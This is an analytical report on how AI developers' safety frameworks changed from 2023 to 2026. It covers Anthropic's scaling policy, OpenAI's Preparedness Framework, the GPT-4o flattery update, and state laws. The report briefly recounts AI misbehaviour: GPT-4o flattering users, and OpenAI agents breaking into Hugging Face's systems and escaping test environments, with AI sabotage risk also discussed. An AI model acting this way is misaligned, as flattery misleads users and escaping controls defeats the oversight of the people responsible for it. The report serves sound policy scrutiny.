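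Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, on 25 March 2025, but did not publish a model card (its equivalent of a system card) until mid-April. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available.

An experimental stage makes sense if a few testers are looking for faults, and Google DeepMind's current framework allows the company to skip the full assessment for such low-risk releases. But Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to free users of its chatbot within days. The "experimental" label then described Google's plans for the product and no longer limited how many people could misuse it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* adds that the first safety report, when it came, was light on details.

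In both cases the dispute was over disclosure, which the developer avoided or postponed by choosing how to classify the release. Neither case shows that a company released a dangerous model or failed to test one. A numeric rule might have given each company a clearer answer, but outsiders could not have checked that answer either, because neither company had disclosed its training compute.

### The GPT-4o update

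The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users shows what can happen when a release falls outside the category that gets the closest scrutiny. OpenAI says every update went through automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, checks for harmful answers, hands-on trials by experienced staff, and a comparison in which a small number of users received the new version. It tested for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, only in releases it considered potentially "frontier", and had outside testers attack only frontier releases and risky new products.

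The update passed these checks, although some expert testers were uneasy about it. They were more concerned about tone and style and did not specifically report flattery. OpenAI's researchers had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time but had no launch test for it.

OpenAI later described its decision to launch anyway as "the wrong call". According to Obsolete, a few days before the reversal, an employee boasted on social media that OpenAI had never shipped an update to its main GPT-4o line so quickly.

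| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 | Changed the model's standing instructions late at night to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 | Began restoring the previous version, which took about a day |

OpenAI could reverse the update quickly because it ran the model on its own servers. It could not have done so if users had downloaded the model's files. The reversal could not undo the effects of any advice that people had already acted on.

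Afterwards OpenAI said it would explicitly approve the model's behavior before each launch, and that problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could block a release. Under the new criteria, staff could stop a launch because of testers' impressions even when the trial with users looked good. OpenAI also promised to add tests for flattery, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates.

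These criteria made the review stricter by relying less on numbers and more on judgment. In April, staff who wanted to delay the launch had only a vague impression to weigh against good scores. Under the new criteria, such an impression is a recognized reason to stop. But OpenAI did not say how strong the doubts must be or how many testers must share them, so a team in a hurry could still decide that the doubts were too weak.

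A compute trigger would almost certainly not have prevented the mistake. The update was a modest adjustment to an existing model and probably increased effective compute by far less than a factor of two. Even if it had reached the trigger, OpenAI would have repeated its tests for weapons and hacking, which don't measure flattery.

### Poor measurement or high cost

Anthropic has explained its changes in the most detail, and its explanations suggest that different parts of the early rules failed for different reasons. The three-month interval was easy to measure, but Anthropic relaxed it because frequent testing took too much of its staff's time.

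The fourfold trigger had a serious measurement problem. Loss on a collection of text is a poor measure of whether a model can guide a novice through a laboratory procedure, and it doesn't change when the model is given new tools. Anthropic also tried to track performance in relevant fields, such as science and coding, but the results depended on which tests it chose and how much weight it gave each.

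By 2026 the tests had become less informative. Explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer use them to show that the risk was low, though passing them did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they end. The company would have learned little from repeating the quick tests after every fourfold increase, and repeating the laboratory trial would have been too slow and expensive.

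Commercial pressure probably made retesting more burdensome, although none of the companies gave it as a reason. A month of testing puts a developer further behind when competitors release new models every few weeks. Obsolete cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days by April 2025. OpenAI replaced its framework that same month, but the timing alone does not show that the two were connected.

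Poor measurement is a good reason to stop relying on a number alone. It is a weaker reason to remove the number, since Anthropic's 2025 policy had already allowed for tests that the number missed. A compute trigger also has an advantage over a calendar, because it adapts to the pace of progress. Anthropic illustrates normal progress in its July 2026 policy with a ninefold increase in effective compute over a year, and a doubled rate of progress with an 81-fold increase. These are examples, not forecasts, but they show how much a fixed interval can miss:

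| Growth in effective compute per year | Time to grow fourfold | Growth in three months | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9× | 7.6 months | 1.7× | 3× |
| 81× | 3.8 months | 3× | 9× |

At the normal rate of growth, a six-month interval is stricter than the fourfold trigger. If that rate doubled, a model could grow ninefold between two reports six months apart, more than the old sixfold buffer allowed for. The fourfold trigger would have required tests after less than four months. Under the current policy, Anthropic would have to notice the acceleration and decide that the new model was significantly more capable, at a time when stopping to test it would cost the most.

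## Anthropic's capability thresholds from 2023 to 2026

Repeating a safety test achieves little unless a bad result has consequences. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop if its models became dangerous faster than it could build safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026. That November it told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Its new policy did not require it to stop anything.

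### The 2023 promise

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put its models of the time at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed some ability to act autonomously. Anthropic had to have each level's safeguards ready before going further. It therefore said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind, in a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

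Anthropic also promised to define each level before reaching the one below it, so it would have to define level 4 by the time it had a level 3 model. This is a fairly pure form of precommitment, because Anthropic would write the rules for each stage before it had a model to sell at that stage.

The policy included an escape clause from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes how it broadened. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Under the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk. The reasoning was that Anthropic would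 then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own systems, and press the US government to act.

Competitors with similar models and weaker safeguards are far more common in this industry than malicious actors close to destroying the world. Anthropic would also have decided for itself whether a rival was "about to pass" a threshold. It never used the clause before replacing the policy.

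Under Anthropic's first policy, a model able to copy itself and adapt to new surroundings would have needed level 3 safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic also changed this threshold, making it a "checkpoint" that required only more testing and faster preparation. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company explains that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more, and later concluded that these abilities did not justify level 3. That conclusion may well be right. Karnofsky had warned that early thresholds would often be in the wrong place.

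### A footnote eight days before a launch

Level 3's deployment standard was meant to stop users from extracting dangerous help, and its security standard was meant to stop people from stealing the model's weights (the files that make up a trained model). On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to the security standard. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under level 3 safeguards.

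The footnote listed the thieves the standard did not have to protect against. Before the change, the only insiders on the list were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. Afterwards the list covered all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders acting for themselves, so the standard no longer had to protect against a skilled engineer who had legitimate access to the weights and decided to sell them.

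The case against Anthropic is mostly about timing. With the launch about a week away, the company presumably knew whether it could stop such an engineer. When JPMorgan's staff replaced their risk model, they also knew that the new one would bring them back under the limit. Mowshowitz complains more generally that Anthropic changed its requirements "somewhat when inconvenient".

Anthropic called the revision minor and explained it in the changelog. It said the biological danger at level 3 came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards for everyone) than from theft. Few employees were in a position to steal the weights, so they did not change the risk much. The other danger at this level was sabotage inside the company by the AI system itself, which did not require theft.

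These arguments have merit, but the one about numbers is incomplete. A single thief who posted the weights online would also give many people a model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not recall it. The argument therefore depends on such a theft being unlikely, which a security standard is supposed to ensure.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, later gave an account that makes the change look more like the result of loose drafting than a sudden retreat. He said people had disagreed about what the standard meant. Some believed it required protection even against skilled employees with authorized access, which he thought unrealistic in the time available, while others had always thought it required less. If the standard was that unclear, Anthropic could choose the reading it could meet, and it did so when it had a product waiting.

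The trigger did produce safeguards. Anthropic adopted level 3 protections because it could no longer make a good case that the biological risk was low, and did not wait for proof that it was high. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something like the policy, because the work involved many teams with other priorities. The protections include classifiers, separate models that watch for dangerous requests and answers. They were less reliable than Anthropic thought. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in them that it had not noticed earlier.

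### Whether level 4 existed

When Anthropic released a model under level 3, it also reached its promised deadline for defining level 4. Critics, including the newsletter Obsolete, accused it of backing away from its commitments.

Anthropic replied that the promise no longer applied. The company had dropped it on 31 March 2025, 52 days before the launch. It explained in the changelog that dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so a model might be far advanced in one and harmless in another. It committed instead to reconsidering its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. The shorter summary on Anthropic's website included this new commitment but left out the removal of the old one.

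Anthropic could also say that it had done much of what it promised. The March version added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. It also split the threshold for AI research in two and gave more detail about the safeguards for each half. So by May 2025 the company had named several abilities that would require more than level 3. But Williams and Freund point out that it never clearly defined the level 4 standards. Readers therefore couldn't tell exactly what Anthropic would have to do if a model reached one of these thresholds.

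### The rewrite of February 2026

The lower of the two AI research thresholds, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to produce an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main ways a model with the wrong goals could do harm and explaining how Anthropic had reduced the risk. The higher threshold, AI R&D-5, was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

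On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the lower threshold. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would have liked. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised when it launched an earlier model.

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the lower threshold, so the company no longer had to write an affirmative case at that level. The single remaining threshold for automated research is the point at which a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic had previously interpreted the higher threshold this way.

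When Anthropic changed the threshold, it knew that it could barely tell whether its model had crossed it, and that showing the next model was below the threshold would probably be harder. In Anthropic's favor, its new Risk Reports include some of what an affirmative case would, and it has to publish them every three to six months whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. The reports also cover some models that only its staff use.

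The larger change was that Anthropic dropped the implied pause. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will keep its level 3 protections. But it had also planned security strong enough to resist theft by states for more dangerous models, and that is now a recommendation to the industry. The company argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research.

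Anthropic had once expected that crossing an important threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. The evidence turned out to be too ambiguous for that, at least in biology.

### Why a costly trigger may stay undeclared

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop development, perhaps for years. He saw no other way to build defenses against state-backed thieves in time. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing these thresholds within about two years. He describes feeling enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic's decisions were unreasonable, but he wanted to remove that pressure.

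When the evidence is very mixed, an honest expert could put the chance that a model has crossed the threshold anywhere from 30 to 60 percent. If declaring a crossing would cost the company a year of sales, everyone involved has a reason to choose 30. They are freer to say 60 if the only consequence is an awkward report. Karnofsky's worry is plausible, because Moore and colleagues' auditors tended to favor the company that had hired them even when nothing depended on their answers.

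Karnofsky's remedy was to make the consequence milder, which should make the declaration more honest but also makes it less useful. Anthropic could instead have kept the consequence and given the decision to someone without a stake in it. Karnofsky would object that a pause by one company would do little good, whoever ordered it, and might be seen as a false alarm. That is a serious objection to the pause, but it is separate from the argument about honesty.

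Williams and Freund reached a mixed verdict. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it but use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly. They preferred the last. They had never thought a pause likely, and a company relying on the escape clause would be tempted to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it was not.

They also saw losses. The promise to pause had meant that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would do more damage to Anthropic's reputation, and an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but justifies the release will not have the same effect. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and some might now weaken theirs without adding anything in return. Williams and Freund suggested low-burden commitments that Anthropic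 could still have made alone, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain level of ability.

Mowshowitz was harsher, although he too preferred an open retreat to a silent one. He complained that people had relied on the promise. When a critic wrote in an online discussion that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, another critic, reports that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and Hubinger later said he had meant only that the thresholds were clear, not that they would never change.

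The distinction is correct, but it would not have reassured someone who had joined Anthropic because of the pause. Mowshowitz also considers the new position weaker than the old escape clause. The clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if someone else was passing a threshold without them. Now Anthropic may be the first to pass one. "From this point, there are no commitments, only statements of intent," he concludes. This is slightly overstated, because Anthropic did commit to publishing reports, and outsiders can check whether it does. He has promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause.

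### Three definitions in five months

Anthropic publishes many new versions of its policy with a redline, a copy in which every change is marked. With these and the changelog, anyone can follow what happened to the threshold for automated research:

| Version | When a model or company crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Lower: it can do an entry-level researcher's job. Higher: it dramatically accelerates progress |
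| February 2026 | It could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost; or progress is twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, plausibly because of AI |
| July 2026 | As in April, but progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed significantly |

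Anthropic described the April change as mostly a clarification. Readers had asked whether doubling referred to AI progress or to researchers' productivity, and Anthropic chose AI progress. But the change also allowed the company to consider the threshold met if it could "observe or expect" the doubling. A forecast was therefore enough, which decided the outcome in November.

The July change made the threshold harder to reach. Besides the additional comparison, Anthropic now requires that the trend "seems likely to lead to" even greater acceleration, whereas in April it required only that the trend "could" do so. The company conceded in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

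Anthropic also redefined a biological threshold in May. The old threshold was a model that could significantly help a team create weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The new one is a model that could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to create a weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19. The new threshold covers less destructive weapons but requires a more capable model. Anthropic's example of "otherwise" is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Using a fixed baseline like this is a sensible precaution, because each new model might look like a small improvement if compared only with the last.

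### What doubling means

Anthropic's ninefold figure for a normal year's progress combines a threefold increase in the computing power a developer uses with a threefold increase in the efficiency of its methods. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so effective compute must grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in that year, not 18-fold.

In general, if effective compute grows by a factor of G in a year, the rate of progress relative to this baseline is

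s = ln G / ln 9.

| Growth in a year | Rate relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| 9× | 1.0 |
| 18× | 1.3 |
| 40× | 1.7 |
| 65× | 1.9 |
| 81× | 2.0 |

A company that doubled its usual yearly growth from 9-fold to 18-fold would be less than a third of the way to the threshold. Near the threshold, small differences in the rate mean large differences in growth. Raising the rate from 1.9 to 2.0 times its usual level raises yearly growth from 65-fold to 81-fold. Anthropic can't measure progress that precisely, so its researchers could disagree in good faith about whether the rate of progress had doubled in a given year.

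With the same figures, the July change makes a difference if human researchers run out of ideas. Without AI, efficiency would then stop improving and effective compute would grow only threefold. If AI tools find the missing gains, growth stays at 9-fold. That equals two threefold increases, so progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI. The rate has therefore doubled on the April comparison, but not on the July comparison, because 9-fold growth is no faster than before.

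Anthropic changed the definition with this kind of case in mind. It wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady 9-fold growth might continue without accelerating. The change makes sense if runaway growth is the only concern, but AI would be doing half the work behind such a company's progress, and the humans might understand much less of what it was building. Anthropic anticipated this in February, when it wrote that it might be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards, but it has not added any.

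### Anthropic's estimate and METR's

In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. In May, METR, the nonprofit that had developed the idea of such policies with Karnofsky, reviewed the section on automated research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey had problems with its sample size and question framing, and METR's own research had shown how badly people estimate such effects. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

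Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August. By then Claude was writing a large majority of the code the company added to its products and systems. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic found AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would have without AI. The company still rated the risk as low, but its best tests of research tasks no longer helped because the models had reached the top of the scale.

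METR then examined the question from inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the work, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free access to its models.

On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. The estimate draws on several kinds of evidence, including an index that combines many benchmarks:

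| Method | Rate since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on its version of the index | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data, with other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less specialized for benchmarks than other companies' models.

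Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could accelerate other developers, which is believable because a description of how to double the pace of research would be valuable to any competitor. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and said that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

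The July definition compares the rate of progress with both the earlier rate and the rate without AI, so a doubled rate alone does not settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If the rate rose from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without AI would have been 1.2. Progress is then twice as fast as before, but only about 1.7 times (2 / 1.2) as fast as it would be without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also arrives at 1.7. On these central estimates, Anthropic would have passed the first comparison and narrowly missed the second, but the uncertainty is much larger than the shortfall.

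Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. She summarizes the test as a doubling of the fastest earlier rate, which Anthropic meets on METR's figures. The remaining condition, that the trend is likely to lead to still faster progress, also seems to hold, since Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR had observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

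In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low. But it thought the August report had understated the acceleration, and it considered it "plausible" that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. It did not conclude that Anthropic had. Even so, Anthropic had made the definition stricter only a week before that date, and nobody outside the company could have raised the question from the public report alone.

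### From "may imminently meet" to met

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it also had to describe the threshold in its prospectus, where a misleading statement about a material fact can lead to lawsuits. Its position changed quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Risk Report | Research is significantly faster, but not twice as fast |
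| 2 November | Prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | Amended prospectus | Anthropic has met the threshold |

METR published its assessment between the two versions of the prospectus. The assessment may have prompted the change, but Anthropic had known the underlying data for longer than METR.

The company based its determination on the progress it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy has allowed this since April, when it began counting expected doubling. It is also good practice, since a warning is more useful before the event than after. But it also helped Anthropic. If the company had said that its current models had crossed the threshold, investors and critics would have asked when that had happened and whether the August report had been wrong.

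The determination is some evidence for Karnofsky's argument. Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold under a definition it had recently made stricter, days after an outside estimate that would have let it claim uncertainty. It might not have done so if the declaration had required a pause during a share sale. But securities law could also explain the declaration, because a company that expects to meet a threshold and tells investors only that it "may" do so risks a lawsuit.

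### What the determination triggers

Most of the consequences depend on further conditions, and Anthropic judges nearly all of them:

| Possible consequence | Does it follow? |
|---|---|
| A pause in development or release | No. Anthropic may pause, as it always could |
| Security against theft by states | No. Anthropic recommends it to the industry |
| A "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely | Not unconditionally. This is also a recommendation |
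| Security research, full logs of AI development, alignment tests and attacks on its own safeguards | Yes, as plans. The detailed goals can change |
| Outside review of a Risk Report | Only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted |
| Delay while Anthropic is ahead | Only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model |
| Delay to match competitors' safeguards | Only if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show the risk is contained |

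Two kinds of delay remain from the old pause. The first applies if Anthropic has a clear lead. It must then hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may resume sooner if it no longer believes its lead is significant. Because several companies release models of similar strength, Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence of such a lead. The second applies only if every relevant competitor has made a strong case for safety, so a single careless competitor is enough to prevent it.

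Outside review is the most concrete consequence. The reviewer would receive a nearly complete version of the Risk Report and publish its criticism, including its view of the redactions. It could not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, must approve the reviewer and can also request a review when the policy does not require one.

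The November determination may not make this review compulsory. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that the model crosses the threshold for automated research. The company has concluded that it meets the threshold, but it based that conclusion on models it expects to build. It could argue that no existing model is highly capable yet, and that a report covering only existing models needs no outside reviewer. The rule for outside review, unlike the rule for delay while Anthropic is ahead, does not mention models the company "will imminently develop".

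Whether redactions count as significant is also a matter of judgment. They do if Anthropic's chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board or the Trust believes that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether to agree with the company's conclusions. After METR's experience, it would be hard to argue that the redacted evidence on automated research is unimportant. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027.

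## OpenAI's cyber thresholds and the pause on Astra

OpenAI still had a commitment to pause when Anthropic dropped its own in February 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework committed the company to halting development of any model that reached the "Critical" level until it had specified the safeguards such a model needed. In August 2026, OpenAI found that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, had reached this level. It paused part of the work, strengthened its safeguards and released Astra on 3 September with the model's most advanced hacking functions restricted.

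### The High and Critical levels

The April 2025 version of the Framework covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI chose these areas because they could lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger.

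OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful to attackers. It rates a model Critical if the model can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

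OpenAI must protect a High model against theft while developing it and have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. A Critical model needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it, because the model might break into OpenAI's own systems.

Staff first run automated tests, for which they choose warning scores in advance. A high score is not conclusive. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to the chief executive or someone he designates, who decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may act without consulting them. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

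### What changed between 2023 and 2025

The first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had a different rule for developing a Critical model:

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First test for Critical in cybersecurity | The model can exploit unknown flaws across all software projects | The model can do so in many hardened, critical systems |
| Condition for developing a Critical model further | Safeguards bring the risk back down to High or below | OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, and its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk |
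| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the evaluations | Outsiders test the model if OpenAI thinks this is warranted and feasible |
| Rehearsals for an emergency | At least once a year | No longer a priority |
| Competitors with weaker safeguards | No clause | OpenAI may lower its requirements, under conditions |

The new definition made the Critical threshold easier to reach. No practical test could show that a model can break into all software, so under the old wording OpenAI could have kept denying that a model met the first criterion. The second criterion, about new kinds of attack, stayed the same.

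The rule on development became less definite. In 2023, OpenAI planned to repeat its dangerous-capability tests on the model with safeguards on, and to continue development only if the result was no worse than High. In 2025 it called this method flawed, presumably because a model that refuses a tester's requests may still comply with a skilled attacker's. It substituted an instruction to "halt further development" until it had specified what would meet a Critical standard.

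OpenAI had thus promised to stop without saying what would allow it to start again. The 2025 Framework includes several pages of example safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as setting stronger requirements for reducing risk in practice. A post soon afterwards, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI had partly conceded this in the Framework, writing that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical.

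The 2023 version also described an imaginary case much like Astra's. In it, staff forecast that a model will become Critical in cybersecurity within six months. The chief executive agrees, the company stops training the model until it has safeguards, and an independent auditor confirms that they are sufficient before development continues. With six months' notice, a company can write a standard before it has a finished product to release.

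### The competitor clause

If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. OpenAI summarized the clause as "we may adjust our requirements", but the full version is more restrictive. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the competitor has done and conclude that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and publish information to support the claim that they are stronger.

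Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 percent of dangerous requests and a competitor's stop 60 percent. OpenAI could argue that criminals will use the competitor's model anyway and lower its own figure to 70 percent, but not below 60. If every developer had the same clause, a single careless company could lead the others to weaken their safeguards to just above its own level, but no further.

Competitors can also influence the decision without this clause, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the existing risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The Framework does not require OpenAI to announce how much this affected the decision. A company reluctant to invoke the clause in public might reach a similar result by judging that its own model adds little risk.

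OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August and September posts about Astra. It defended the release by citing its safeguards, although other powerful models were on the market.

### California and New York turn promises into duties

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A large developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has annual revenue above $500 million.

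The law requires each company to describe the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk, but does not set a limit on how dangerous a model may be. Each company must also explain how it decides that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. The company therefore writes its own material change threshold, and the state can fine it for not following what it wrote.

An AI developer in California that makes a material modification to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need permission to lower a threshold. A medical device maker has to ask the FDA before lowering a target in its change plan. California's law sets no numerical test for what makes a modification material, so the developer also makes the first judgment about that.

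New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiating amendments, is similar:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Much the same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
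| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

These fines are small for companies of this size. In the earlier example, a firm earned an extra $40 million by releasing a model that had failed its safety test. Even if it were certain to be fined $1 million, it would still be $39 million better off, so the fine alone would not make its safety promise worth keeping. However, a court might find several violations, and a public finding that a company broke its safety promises could drive customers away.

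SB 53 also sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe than the Preparedness Framework does. Under the law, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage would meet the law's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's, which is hundreds of billions of dollars.

OpenAI wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework for California and EU law. It applies only the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, which also contains practices that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI might now argue that California can enforce only the governance document. If that argument held, OpenAI could break some of its promises about Critical models without breaking the law.

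### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had already been planning as though each new model could reach that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards its own framework required and had therefore broken the new law.

The disagreement was about one row of a table, which lists the safeguards OpenAI requires for a model that is High in cybersecurity. For "large-scale internal deployment", these include protection against misalignment, meaning that the model acts against its developer's intentions. In the neighboring column, OpenAI warns that a model able to get around its controls could undermine OpenAI's other protections "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", the ability to carry out a long series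 of actions without human direction.

The Midas Project read the list of safeguards literally and argued that, because GPT-5.3-Codex counted as High, OpenAI needed protection against misalignment before using it widely inside the company. OpenAI answered that it needed this protection only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which it did not believe the model had. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with the law. The office of California's attorney general, which enforces SB 53, would not confirm or deny an investigation.

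The watchdog has the better reading of the text, because the list of required safeguards contains no condition about autonomy. OpenAI's reading has some support, however. The explanation of the danger mentions autonomy, and elsewhere in the Framework OpenAI suggests requiring a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has both long-range autonomy and a High ability.

OpenAI could have prevented the dispute by adding "if it also has long-range autonomy" to the list. It would then have needed a way to decide whether a model had this ability. The Framework treats long-range autonomy only as a subject for research and sets no capability threshold for it. On OpenAI's reading, the safeguard therefore also depended on a second threshold that did not exist yet.

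The dispute also exposes a weakness in SB 53. The attorney general has a clear case against a company that breaks a precise promise. But if the promise is loosely worded, the company can choose the more convenient meaning when it has a model to release, and the state then has to prove that meaning wrong.

### Astra from alarm to release

In the weeks before OpenAI tested Astra, some of the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while taking a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks, and that OpenAI had deliberately lowered the agents' safeguards for the tests.

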